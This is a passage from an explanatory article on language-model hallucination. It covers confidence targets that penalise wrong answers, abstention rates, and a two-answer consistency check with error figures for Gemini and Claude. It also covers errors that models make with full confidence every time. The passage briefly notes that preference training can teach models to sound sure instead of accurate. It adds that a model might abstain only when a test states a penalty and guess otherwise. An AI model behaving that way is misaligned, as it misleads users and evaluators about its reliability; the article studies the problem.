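Stating the incentive improved every model's score, and adding the check improved it further. The models abstained more often when the target was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, so a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right.

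This is encouraging evidence for confidence targets, but it comes from one set of short factual questions. The researchers used each model's default settings, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the models.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely specify a confidence target in ordinary use. A model could learn to abstain when a test states the penalty for a wrong answer but still guess when a user asks a question without stating one. A fixed penalty also treats all mistakes as equally serious, although inventing the meaning of an acronym usually matters less than overstating how many people an elevator can carry. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined also has no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess".

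They state the target anyway because developers would otherwise have to guess how cautious a model should be. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may score higher under one scoring rule and a bolder model under another, but a single model can adapt to both rules if the prompt states the penalty.

### When the model is consistently wrong

In a summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. But this doesn't prevent errors that a model makes with certainty. If a model gives the answer every time that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, its semantic entropy is zero. It may also rate the answer as true, and then a stated penalty for wrong answers would not make it abstain.

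The two-answer check gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. Wrong answers that passed the check made up 9% of all responses for Gemini and 20% for Claude. Most were answers the model had given twice, though the model may also have misjudged some pairs as consistent. Among the answers a user would have seen, about 13% of Gemini's and 37% of Claude's were wrong. Taking more than two samples might catch some of these errors, but not those the model makes every time.

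According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their preferences can teach a model to sound sure instead of being accurate. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were poorly calibrated after such training, although a single temperature adjustment largely corrected this on three tests. But when confidence is lowered across the board, a wrong true-or-false judgement made with high confidence still scores above a correct one made with low confidence.

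False demonstrations can cause the same problem. If they lead a model to give the same wrong label every time, sampling again from the same prompt will only make that label look reliable. Repeating the question without the demonstrations, or with different ones, could produce a different answer and reveal the doubt. If the model gives the false answer under every prompt, only outside evidence, such as a reliable document, is likely to expose the error.
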